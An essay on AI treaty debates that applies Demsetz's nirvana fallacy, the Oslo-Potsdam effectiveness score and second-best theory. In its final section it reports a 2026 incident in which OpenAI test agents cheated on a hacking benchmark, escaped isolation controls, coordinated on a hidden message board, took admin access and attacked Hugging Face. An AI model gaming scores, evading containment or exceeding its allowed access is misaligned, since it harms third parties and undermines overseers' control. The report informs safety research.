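# Comparing realistic rather than idealized alternatives in AI governance debates

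## The nirvana fallacy and the choice it distorts

Governments, researchers and AI companies disagree about whether states should limit artificial intelligence by treaty. An international AI regime is a set of rules on AI that states agree among themselves, along with any bodies that monitor and enforce those rules. The dispute centers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. People on both sides often judge a real arrangement by how far it falls short of an ideal, even though the choice is between real arrangements. Economists call this the nirvana fallacy.

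A skeptic of AI treaties may describe a treaty with the usual problems, such as slow negotiations, late ratifications and some cheating that inspectors miss. The skeptic then compares it with a market in which companies test their models thoroughly and customers abandon careless companies. The treaty looks worse because the skeptic has idealized only the market.

An advocate may compare a treaty that every relevant state signs and obeys with a race, meaning competition in which developers or states cut safety effort because they fear falling behind. The advocate pictures the race at its worst, with no company holding anything back and no government stepping in, so the treaty looks better.

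Both have skipped the baseline, which is what would most likely happen if states did not adopt the treaty. For frontier AI, a realistic baseline includes national laws, companies' own safety commitments and export controls (national restrictions on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI technology abroad), each working about as well as such measures usually do. An agreement's value is the difference it makes to this baseline. Still, it is easy to understand why people are drawn to the extremes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on AI and the balance of power in society, describes a policy debate that swings between the fear that regulation will stifle innovation and the fear that weak oversight will expose the public to catastrophe. People who hold either fear strongly probably study that danger in detail and the opposite one only roughly.

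### Demsetz's quarrel with Arrow

The idea came out of a dispute over who should pay for research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of money into invention. He began with an imaginary economy in which people can trade "commodity-options." The buyer of such a contract pays now, and the seller delivers a quantity of wheat, say, only if the rains are good. If there were a market for every such contract, people could pass each risk to whoever minds it least, and firms would no longer avoid a promising project merely because it might fail. Real economies lack most of these contracts. Insurance and company shares shift some of the risk, but they also weaken incentives. A fire policy, for example, gives the owner less reason to prevent fires, an effect economists call moral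 hazard.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Anyone who buys it can copy it for almost nothing. Once it exists, the best use of it is to let everyone have it free, which leaves the inventor with no reward. Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy would underinvest in invention, especially basic research, and that an optimal allocation would require the government or another body not run for profit to finance it.

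In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected to the form of this argument. He distinguished two ways of judging policy in the paper's opening passage, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints. Analysts who take the "nirvana approach" compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and call the existing arrangement inefficient if they find discrepancies. Analysts who take the "comparative institution approach" ask which of the real alternatives would cope best with the problem. They may use an ideal as a standard, provided they measure every practical alternative against it and choose the one that falls least short. Scholars now use the term comparative institutional analysis for choosing among arrangements by how each would work in practice, including its costs and failures.

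Suppose an ideal arrangement would prevent 100 units of harm, an actual treaty 55, and the baseline 40, leaving costs aside for now. A skeptic can truthfully report that the treaty falls 45 units short of the ideal, and an advocate that the baseline falls 60 short. But the decision depends on the 15-unit difference between the treaty and the baseline, which neither has mentioned.

It is not clear that Arrow deserved the criticism. His conclusion includes the words "as compared with an ideal," and he pointed out that most basic research already took place outside industry, so the alternative he recommended had something of a record. In his last pages, he asks how a government would decide how much to spend and how it would get value for the money. He also acknowledges abuses in military contracts that reimburse a firm's costs, and a bias in government against risky projects. The Fraser Institute's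 *The Nirvana Approach*, an account sympathetic to Demsetz, reports that he acknowledged these pages but complained that they never led Arrow to reconsider the charge that the market was inefficient. That seems a fair complaint about the order of the argument, but it does not show that Arrow had ignored the alternative. Seven years before Demsetz, Charles Hitch, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, made the same point in a comment published in the same volume as Arrow's paper. He thought it did no good to denounce cost-reimbursement contracts without proposing a practical alternative.

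### Three errors, open to both sides

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach makes people prone to three mistakes in particular. Jiawei Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) finds the same mistakes in proposals to regulate AI. The examples below show how each could enter the treaty debate. They use a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing power a developer may use to train any one model and requires inspections of large data centers. The skeptics and advocates in them are also invented.

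One mistake is to find faults in one arrangement and assume that the alternative would be better. Arrow had found faults in private financing and recommended public financing. Demsetz replied that examining free enterprise alone cannot show whether the government would do better. The Fraser Institute likens this mistake to a figure skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second. A treaty skeptic makes it by arguing that governments should leave safety to the companies because inspectors would miss some hidden data centers. That argument contains no evidence on whether companies under competitive pressure would catch more dangerous models than imperfect inspections would. A treaty advocate makes it by arguing that an international agency should license every large training run because companies have rushed models to market. The agency might be unable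 to hire enough engineers, or its member states might deadlock over each license, and the advocate has not examined either possibility.

The "free lunch" fallacy ignores what a remedy costs. Arrow treated the missing commodity-options as a sign that markets handle risk badly. Demsetz answered that such contracts cost money to create and market, and that their absence wastes nothing when the cost exceeds the benefit. He compared uninsured risks to iron ore that miners leave in the ground because extracting it would cost too much, which no one considers inefficient.

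In the treaty debate, an advocate makes this mistake by saying that every month of delay adds a month of safety research, without subtracting the medicines that arrive a month later or the burden of inspection, which includes exposing companies' trade secrets. A skeptic makes the reverse mistake by adding up the burdens of inspection and delay and treating the total as what rejecting the treaty would save. Without a treaty, governments would have more reason to spy on one another's AI programs and to prepare for surprises, and somebody would bear the losses from any accident that the cap would have prevented. As with the iron ore, a treaty that leaves the smallest data centers uninspected may have stopped at the right place, if the burden of finding the last few would outweigh the risk they pose.

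The remaining error Demsetz identified is to suppose that people could be different. Arrow had observed that insurance stays incomplete because insured people take less care. Demsetz agreed, but treated this carelessness as an ordinary cost of providing insurance, like the cost of employees shirking when their employer isn't watching. A market is not inefficient just because it would work better if people behaved better. Giving the job to a government does not make people behave better either. According to the Fraser Institute, Demsetz noted that officials dislike risk as much as anyone, and that politicians afraid of losing office held back postal improvements that might have led to layoffs.

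A treaty skeptic makes this mistake by expecting governments to cheat whenever it benefits them while expecting executives to shelve a lucrative model out of prudence. An advocate makes it by assuming that companies will cut corners under pressure but that ministers under the same pressure will keep their word. Economists of the public choice school, who study politics with the tools they use on markets, reject both views. In *Behavioral symmetry*, Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025) write that an analyst should make the same assumptions about a person in a market as about a person in politics. If fear of falling behind leads companies to skimp on testing, it will also tempt states to defect, meaning to break or leave an agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Likewise, a skeptic who predicts that states will defect should predict that companies will break their promises. People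 may still behave differently in the two settings, since a minister facing inspectors and a chief executive facing shareholders have different things to lose, but the rule requires that the difference come from the setting.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has described much the same mistake in arguments about economic systems. In a 2014 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he named it the "Cohen Fallacy" after G. A. Cohen, whose book *Why Not Socialism?*, in Brennan's view, compares socialism with perfect people to capitalism with real ones. Brennan accepts comparing two ideals or two realistic versions, because each comparison teaches something about what is desirable at that level of idealization. States deciding whether to sign a treaty need to compare realistic options, since the ideal treaty is not available.

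### What the charge of fallacy leaves open

It is still reasonable to point out flaws, because nobody can compare two arrangements without knowing the flaws of each. If inspectors could not detect a secret training run, negotiators would need to know, and they might redesign the inspections. The mistake is to conclude from a treaty's flaw alone that we are better off without the treaty, or from companies' broken promises alone that a treaty would do better.

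Catching an opponent in the fallacy proves just as little about one's own preferred option. Demsetz conceded that an arrangement better than the insurance market "may well" exist, and said only that Arrow had not demonstrated one (quoted in the blog Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz later tried to demonstrate one in *Information and economic efficiency* (1994). They offered a proof that markets with moral hazard are inefficient under their assumptions, and identified what a government can do that the market cannot. They also acknowledged other papers that reach the opposite result from different assumptions. The theoretical question therefore stayed open, and a proof about what a government could do would not settle what an actual government would do.

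Demsetz gave the removal of a legal monopoly as an example of a good case for change. He thought economists could recommend it with some confidence because they could credibly assume that the monopoly can be eliminated and that its replacement, market competition, works in fairly predictable ways. An advocate of an AI treaty can try to meet the same standard by showing that states could bring the treaty into force and that there is some basis for predicting how its inspectorate would behave. A skeptic who prefers to rely on company commitments needs equivalent evidence about the companies.

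People who know the fallacy by name can still examine the realistic flaws of only one option. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an American law article, invokes Demsetz against new statutes on technology. It lists ways enforcement goes wrong, including agencies captured by industry, officials who pick targets for publicity and staff who over-regulate to protect their careers, and it warns that lawmakers are really choosing between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be." It favors courts that adapt old legal principles case by case. The list is useful evidence against legislation, but the case for courts needs a similar list of the ways courts go wrong. The article supplies one entry when it admits that the usual tools for finding fault falter when an accident involves an opaque neural network.

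The legal scholar Neil Komesar made a similar objection to Richard Epstein, who wanted courts to compensate far more property owners for losses caused by regulation. Daniel Cole recounts the objection in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013). Komesar pointed out that courts can hear only a small fraction of the claims Epstein's rule would generate, and that a judiciary large enough to hear them all would be a different institution. He suspected that most owners might be better off with the failures of legislatures.

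Cole makes the same criticism of Demsetz himself. In 1967, two years before he attacked Arrow, Demsetz published *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, which tries to explain why societies tend to move from common to private property. It assumes a community whose members may all hunt freely for furs and can change that rule only by unanimous consent. Any holdout can then block a limit on hunting, so regulating the commons looks very costly, and Demsetz concluded that private ownership was preferable. According to Cole, most of the article concerns the cost of regulating the commons, and Demsetz made no effort to estimate the cost of converting it to private property. Cole adds in a footnote that private ownership may have all the virtues Demsetz claimed for it, but that the analysis does not establish them.

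Even the person who coined the phrase slipped like this, so defining the fallacy well evidently offers little protection against it. Cole, following Komesar, warns of a cycle in which market failures prompt government solutions, whose failures then prompt calls for the market again. To avoid this cycle, he proposes comparing the expected costs of a remedy with the observed costs of the problem. Even that comparison is uneven for AI treaties, because existing arrangements have a record, while analysts have to forecast how an unsigned treaty would perform from the history of other treaties. They also have to forecast the baseline, because frontier AI changes so quickly that last year's record of company conduct or national regulation may be a poor guide to what states would face without a treaty during the years it would have been in force.

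## How to score an agreement against what would happen without it

Researchers who study environmental treaties also have to judge each treaty against a world without it. They call a treaty and its rules and institutions a "regime." Groups in Oslo and Potsdam developed closely related ways of measuring how well a regime works, now known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution. The most compact version is a formula in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000). Helm and Sprinz built it for air pollution but thought it could also apply to trade and security, and nothing in the arithmetic prevents its use for AI agreements.

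### The effectiveness score

The formula needs three numbers. The no-regime outcome (NR) is the baseline under another name. Actual performance (AP) is what happened with the agreement in place. The collective optimum (CO) is what a perfect regime would have achieved. The effectiveness score is then:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

The score is what the regime added to the baseline divided by the most that any regime could have added. A regime that made no difference scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

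An analyst first has to decide what to measure. Helm and Sprinz chose cuts in emissions, an intermediate step between the rules a regime produces and the health of lakes and forests. They rejected counting rules because governments may ignore them, and they rejected measuring the health of lakes and forests because recovery can take many years. For an AI treaty, a comparable measure might be the number of very large training runs that go ahead without a safety inspection. That number is a better indicator of danger than a count of ratifications, and it is easier to observe than the probability of a catastrophe.

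Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required its members to cut sulfur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Across Europe, including countries that never signed, emissions fell by 49 percent. But governments had other reasons to cut, and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989. The experts Helm and Sprinz consulted thought emissions would have fallen by 41 percent without the treaty, so its share was about 8 percentage points. Since a perfect regime would have achieved a 62 percent cut, the score was 0.39 (the percentages are rounded).

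Portugal scored 0.59 even though its emissions rose by 13 percent, because the experts estimated that they would have risen by 20 percent without the regime. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the 13 percent rise would look like failure.

To estimate the no-regime outcome, teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert from each of three groups: government, environmental groups and universities. They asked how large a cut the country's government would have made on its own over the same years. A specialist with long experience of the regime answered the same question for every country, and the researchers averaged the answers where the two sources differed.

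Helm and Sprinz used those answers to calculate the optimum, which is the set of cuts that would minimize the total cost to all the countries together, including cross-border harm. A government acting alone should cut pollution until the next ton costs more to remove than the harm it does at home, because it has no reason to count the harm that blows across the border. The cut it would have made alone therefore indicates roughly how much it cares about pollution damage. Because the optimum is calculated from this baseline, a mistake in the baseline also distorts the optimum.

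They did not use the treaty's own target as the optimum. Governments often promise only what they already intend to do, so a weak treaty that everyone obeyed would have received a perfect score.

### One treaty, three baselines

Suppose an index measured the risk from frontier AI, with lower numbers meaning less risk. No such index exists, and the numbers here are invented. An ideal regime would bring the index down to 5, and a real treaty, with the usual gaps and violations, would bring it down to 14. A realistic forecast without the treaty is 20. The score is (14 − 20) / (5 − 20) = −6 / −15 = 0.4. Both differences are negative because lower is better, and the signs cancel.

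An advocate who assumes a worst-case race might put the baseline at 50 instead. A skeptic who assumes companies and national regulators will do nearly everything right might put it at 10.

| Assumed baseline | Points the treaty gains | Points an ideal regime would gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (20) | 6 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Worst case (50) | 36 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Idealized (10) | −4 | 5 | −0.8 |

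The treaty brings the index to 14 in every row, yet it looks excellent in one, harmful in another and moderately useful in the third. The negative score means that the world would have been safer without the treaty. It falls outside the range Helm and Sprinz intended, because they expected real policies to land between the baseline and the optimum.

The ideal matters much less to a government deciding whether to sign, because only the baseline determines whether the treaty helps. If the ideal were 0 instead of 5, the score against the realistic baseline would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and if it were 10, the score would rise to 0.6. The treaty would gain 6 points in each case, because changing the ideal changes only the scale.

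This also means that nobody has to know the baseline exactly. Costs aside, this treaty is worth having as long as the index would otherwise be above 14. Two experts who put the baseline at 18 and 30 disagree about how much the treaty would help but agree that it would. Deciding whether the baseline is above or below 14 is still hard, but it is easier than settling on a precise value.

Scores become unreliable when the baseline is already close to the ideal, because the score then divides by a small number. Helm and Sprinz tested for this by calculating how far each score would move if actual performance changed by one percentage point. Italy's score for nitrogen oxide emissions, which a separate protocol covered, would move by 1.41, more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who believes that existing arrangements will remove nearly all the risk from AI would do better to use the difference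 in points instead of the score.

### The quarrel over the no-regime outcome

Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental regimes, criticized the method in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal set out and answered his objections in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003).

Much of the dispute is about Helm and Sprinz's use of game theory. They treat the no-regime outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which each government does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Young pointed out that there can be several such equilibria, with no way to tell which one would have come about. He also thought that the concept leaves no room for governments to cooperate outside a treaty. That makes it a worst-case baseline, which exaggerates the regime's contribution, as in the table row with a baseline of 50. Population, economic growth and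 technology also shape the outcome, and he doubted that a model of governments' choices could account for them all.

Hovi and colleagues conceded that several equilibria may exist. They rejected the charge that the method assumes the worst, because players in a game need not be selfish and an equilibrium can include a good deal of cooperation. They cited experiments in which people can keep money or put it into a common pot that grows and is then shared. People who cared only about their own money would contribute nothing, but in a single round the subjects put in 40 to 60 percent on average. When the game was repeated, contributions typically fell to 15 or 20 percent after five rounds. In any case, the acid rain study had taken its baseline from experts who knew how much the countries were already cooperating. Hovi and colleagues agreed that an ideal model would include the missing factors,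 but replied that every theory in political science leaves things out and that Young had not offered a better one.

They also distinguished between predicting an exact value and predicting a direction. If an analyst scores two versions of a regime and leaves the same factors out of both estimates, the errors may be about equal. Both scores will be wrong, but the better version will probably still get the better score. This is a good defense when negotiators are choosing between a treaty with surprise inspections and one without. I would not extend it to the choice between a treaty and no treaty, because an error in the baseline then affects only one side of the comparison and does not cancel out.

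Young also objected to the collective optimum, since people disagree about what counts as optimal. Helm and Sprinz's own figures support his objection. They assumed that the harm from acid rain grows faster than the pollution does. When they assumed instead that it grows in proportion to pollution, the optimal sulfur cut rose from 62 to 76 percent and the score dropped from 0.39 to 0.24, although the treaty and its baseline were unchanged. Young also worried that a regime could score well while doing more harm than good overall, because the score covers only the problem that the regime addresses. For example, if the burden of inspections and the delay to useful products were as bad as 7 points of risk, the invented AI treaty would do net harm despite its score of 0.4. Analysts therefore need to estimate such harms separately, both for the treaty and for the arrangements that would exist without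 it, and subtract them from the benefits of each.

In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, answered that their method was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that comparing a regime only with its absence can show whether it made a difference, but not whether it solved the problem. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, still considered their formula attractive in concept but hard to put into practice.

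Both sides accept that analysts must estimate what would happen without an agreement. Hovi and colleagues list five ways to do it. Analysts can start from conditions before the treaty and trace what the treaty changed, but this works poorly where conditions change fast. They can use statistics to separate a treaty's effect from other influences, but this requires data on many cases, and there are no past treaties on frontier AI to draw on. They can weigh what each government stands to gain and lose, but nobody has good figures for the damage that advanced AI might do. That leaves simulations of political decisions and panels of experts, which both depend heavily on the judgment of the people who run them.

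The choice of experts could easily decide the result. Young noticed that political scientists who write detailed case studies tend to find that environmental regimes matter, while economists who run quantitative studies tend to doubt it. He suspected that their attitudes toward political institutions partly explained this. A panel on AI treaties should therefore include people from both traditions and publish the spread of their estimates as well as the average. Hovi and colleagues recommend much the same. They also favor a "minimal-rewrite rule," under which the analyst imagines a world without the regime, in this case the AI treaty, while changing as little else in history as possible.

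### The same assumptions on both sides

Analysts can check such estimates for bias by using the symmetry rule from public choice theory, which makes the same assumptions about people in politics as about people in markets. The rule covers knowledge and competence as well as motives, and it applies to national officials, companies and treaty bodies. If a national regulator struggles to understand a new model, an international agency that recruits from the same small pool of engineers will struggle too.

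The invented index can show what happens when someone breaks the rule. Suppose the index would stand at 23 with no safety measures. Full compliance with national rules and company commitments would lower it by 6 points, and full compliance with the treaty would lower it by another 12, to the ideal of 5. Now assume that everyone keeps half of what they promise, and that half the compliance brings half the benefit. The baseline is then 20, the treaty lowers the index to 14, and the score is 0.4, as before.

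An advocate might assume that states keep the whole treaty while companies and national regulators still keep half of their promises. The treaty then brings the index to 8 and scores 0.8. A skeptic might assume that companies and regulators keep every promise without a treaty, but that everyone keeps only half with one. The baseline then falls to 17, the treaty brings the index only to 14, and the score is 0.25. Both change the score without offering evidence about the treaty.

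An agreement and its alternative may still perform differently where their settings differ. Inspectors who can enter a data center unannounced may catch more violations than a company's own auditors, but they may catch fewer if their government wants violations kept quiet. For each such difference, the analyst should ask whether the feature that causes it could be added to the alternative.

### Why the option nearest the ideal may not be the best

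Demsetz advised choosing the arrangement that falls least short of the ideal. This is straightforward when a single index measures results. If the ideal scores 5, an arrangement that scores 14 is closer to it than one that scores 20. But negotiators have a list of provisions rather than an index, and they may be tempted to draft the ideal treaty and then secure as many of its provisions as they can.

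*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, explains why this can go wrong. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold together. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of them cannot hold, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the others, even where that remains possible. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who sets out to bake a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. The cook would do better to buy a cake or bake something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

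*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarizes an example about tariffs from the original paper. A small country produces one good and imports two others, cloth and wine. The ideal is to have no tariffs. Suppose that the government cannot remove the tariff on wine, so people drink too little of it and buy too much of the domestic good. Abolishing the tariff on cloth may then not be the best policy, because the best tariff depends on whether people buy cloth together with the other goods or instead of them. If they tend to buy cloth together with the domestic good, the best tariff on cloth is higher than the one on wine, because it also discourages purchases of the domestic good. If they tend to buy cloth together with wine, the government should subsidize cloth. If cloth competes with both, the best tariff lies somewhere between zero and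 the tariff on wine.

An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. Under an ideal treaty, developers would give full technical details of their most capable models to an international inspectorate that never leaks. If the real inspectorate cannot keep secrets, full disclosure might hand dangerous models to spies and criminals. A treaty that only lets inspectors check computing records might be safer, even though it has fewer of the ideal provisions. Skeptics face the same problem. In an ideal market, developers compete vigorously and pay for all the damage they cause. If real developers do not pay for that damage, more competition could make matters worse.

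The theorem shows that a partial treaty's resemblance to the ideal is not evidence that it is better or worse than no treaty. To find out, somebody has to work out how its provisions would interact. Lipsey notes in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017) that the theorem holds for any goal people try to maximize, not only economic welfare.

Some economists have doubted that the theory of second best is much use in practice. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a Mercatus Center article, treats it as suitable for blackboard demonstrations but not for real public issues. Davis and Whinston complained in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967) that most work on the subject implicitly assumed an all-knowing policymaker, which the symmetry rule would forbid. Lipsey answers a related complaint, that the theory assumes a benevolent policymaker, by pointing out that the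 proof concerns a policy's results, not the reasons for adopting it. He agrees that no government could calculate a second-best optimum for a whole economy, and recommends looking for improvements in particular situations, using theory, evidence and a large amount of judgment.

### Remediableness and the pull of the status quo

The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a test for comparing real alternatives, which he called remediableness. Under this test, an existing arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a better, feasible alternative and put it into effect with an expected net gain. Otherwise, analysts should presume that it is efficient.

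A call for "global coordination" on AI would fail the test because it describes no arrangement to compare with the present one. A draft treaty with inspection procedures, a budget and a plausible list of signatories could be compared, but its supporters would still have to show that its benefits outweigh its running costs, the effort and expense of getting it adopted, and any concessions to reluctant states.

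Critics object that the test favors whatever exists, because it counts start-up costs against a new institution but not against an existing one, which has already incurred them. It also counts political resistance against a change, so people who profit from a bad arrangement can help it pass the test by fighting harder to keep it. Suppose that the invented treaty gains 6 points and loses 2 for the difficulty of getting it adopted, so it passes. If companies lobby until it loses 7, it fails, and analysts should presume that the baseline is efficient, even though the treaty would be just as good once in force. Williamson did allow critics to rebut the presumption. A simpler safeguard is to report separately how much better the treaty would be in operation and how hard it would be to adopt.

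Lipsey's 2017 paper examines a more general argument for leaving things alone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had considered the case of policymakers who know too little to tell which direction would be an improvement. He assumed that each further step away from the best policy does more damage than the last. A step in the wrong direction then does more harm than a step in the right direction does good, so policymakers who can't tell which is which do better on average by not moving. Ng took this as a reason to follow the ideal rules when in doubt. Lipsey replied that the same logic applies from any starting point, so it supports the status quo instead.

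But Lipsey also rejected Ng's assumption. Raising a tax on peanuts does more and more damage only up to a point. Once nobody buys peanuts, raising it further changes nothing. Where the damage has begun to level off, a change made without knowing whether it will help gains more on average than it loses. Policymakers who do not know whether they have reached that point therefore have no general reason to prefer either the status quo or change.

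If states reject a treaty on frontier AI, the status quo will still change, because companies will go on training more capable models and governments will go on revising their laws and export controls. The arrangements that Williamson's test would protect are only a few years old, so their survival is weak evidence that they work.

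## The skeptics' comparison of a flawed treaty with an ideal market

Some skeptics would keep those young arrangements anyway, because they expect an international body to do worse. A treaty that included both the United States and China would take years to negotiate, they argue, and by then its rules would describe models that nobody used anymore. The body enforcing it would struggle to hire engineers, because AI companies pay far more, so it would depend on those companies for information. The largest companies would have the most to gain from shaping the rules and could use them to keep out smaller rivals. Any organization able to stop a training run anywhere in the world could abuse that power, or fall under the control of a government that would. But companies know their own models, can fix a fault the day they find it, and lose customers when their products fail. Governments should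 therefore leave development to competition, these skeptics conclude, and let the courts deal with any damage.

The claims about treaty bodies in that argument may all be true, but the conclusion also depends on its claims about companies, and skeptics differ a good deal in how much evidence they offer for those.

### What skeptics would have instead

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized global regulation in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He doubts that rival governments would honor strict worldwide limits, and he warns that enforcing them could require surveillance that is itself dangerous. He prefers "soft law," meaning informal standards and norms, along with continuing talks among governments, companies and professional bodies. Thierer is comparing two real options, since soft law already exists in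 many industries. But his doubt about governments applies to both. A government that would break a treaty it had signed would probably ignore an informal norm too, and it would face lighter consequences for doing so.

American officials have been blunter. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He said a flourishing future would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management. That December, an executive order called for American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation," according to a January article in Fortune (2026). In September 2026, President Trump turned down calls for greater oversight, PBS News reported in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026). Weeks later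 he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

These statements compare bureaucrats at their worst with statesmen and companies at their best. Nobody favors cumbersome regulation, so the order's supporters would need to show that regulation is cumbersome, not just call it that. The statesmen Kratsios trusts to be prudent at home would also negotiate a treaty and appoint its officials. The administration has been more flexible in practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that AI companies must own their risks, but also that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

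David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, offered a more specific alternative in reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, and after that there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea.

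Sacks told the two executives to go ahead, writing that their companies were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." But *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed suspending antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, or creating an approval process to replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture," in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to police it.

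A voluntary slowdown by the leading companies is a real option, and they could start it much sooner than governments could agree on a treaty. Sacks's worry about the alternative is also realistic, since the companies would certainly try to influence any approval process. But a voluntary slowdown might not last, because each company would have to trust the others not to resume in secret, and companies that had not joined could catch up. Sacks relies on product liability and market pressure to keep companies careful, so his comparison depends on whether he is right about how well those work.

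*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary AI safety accord that six American companies signed and the White House published at the end of September. People who prefer the accord to an international agreement can fairly point out that the accord already exists. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) quotes Altman calling it "much better than nothing" and reports that he said more would be needed. For the next year or so, the realistic alternative to the accord may well be nothing. But companies can keep the accord while governments negotiate, so it belongs in the baseline against which a treaty is judged.

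### What Zhang's claim depends on

Zhang has made the fullest use of Demsetz against AI regulation so far. He objects that people who propose licenses and audits describe the failings of AI companies without explaining why governments would do better. He thinks governments lack technical expertise, gather and process information badly, and respond slowly to change. He also argues that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require zero risk and would leave users with a chatbot that mostly apologizes. All his examples are domestic, but an international inspectorate could easily have the same weaknesses.

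Zhang then claims that "under sufficient market forces," companies will improve their models and reduce the risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously." If "sufficient" means strong enough to make companies reduce risk, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any actual market. If it means as strong as the forces that AI companies face today, the claim needs evidence.

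Zhang offers little support for the view that competition makes companies safer. In the preprint, he cites only his own earlier article on chatbot output, where competition may well work because users can see a bad answer and try another chatbot. In the published version, he also cites two chapters of *Competition Overdose*. The book is an odd source for this view, because Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi use its subtitle to blame "free market mythology" for turning citizens into "market servants."

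Zhang does qualify the claim. Just before making it, he says that self-regulation "sometimes" works, especially when users can see the improvement and want it, and at the end he says that he is not challenging the conclusion of any specific proposal. With these qualifications, he gives policymakers a good reason to study how governments fail. A skeptic who quotes the claim without those limits is comparing actual governments with a market that always faces enough pressure to regulate itself.

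Competition reduces a risk only if customers notice it, care about it and can switch to a safer supplier. The supplier must also expect to gain more from being safer than it would lose by releasing its model later. These conditions hold for some AI risks and fail for others, and events in 2026 provide examples of both.

### The market in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They got around the controls OpenAI had set up to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model for internal use only, and the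 tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had an answer they had obtained by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to reject it because of material they had found online. They looked for ways around the scorer, and some ended up attacking Hugging Face. The break-in did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected.

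METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

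The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But they had agreed with the company to look only at the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all their data came from a single week that OpenAI had defined as relevant. They did not examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate, all of which a customer or insurer would want to know when deciding how far to trust the company.

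The timeline fits "voluntarily" better than "continuously." Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realize its significance. They had the affected service rebuilt and resumed the tests, and the agents soon had a new message board. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on July 21 the company disclosed that its models were involved.

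After that, OpenAI did much of what a believer in self-regulation would expect. It quarantined the research model, delayed major training runs, tightened its isolation of test systems and put more computing power into monitoring. It had selfish reasons, because the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. But it made these changes only after the agents had harmed another company.

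OpenAI was not unusual in having such problems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent investigations of the most serious ones. But a count of incidents does not measure how common they are, and companies that look harder will find more.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests, reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

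| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
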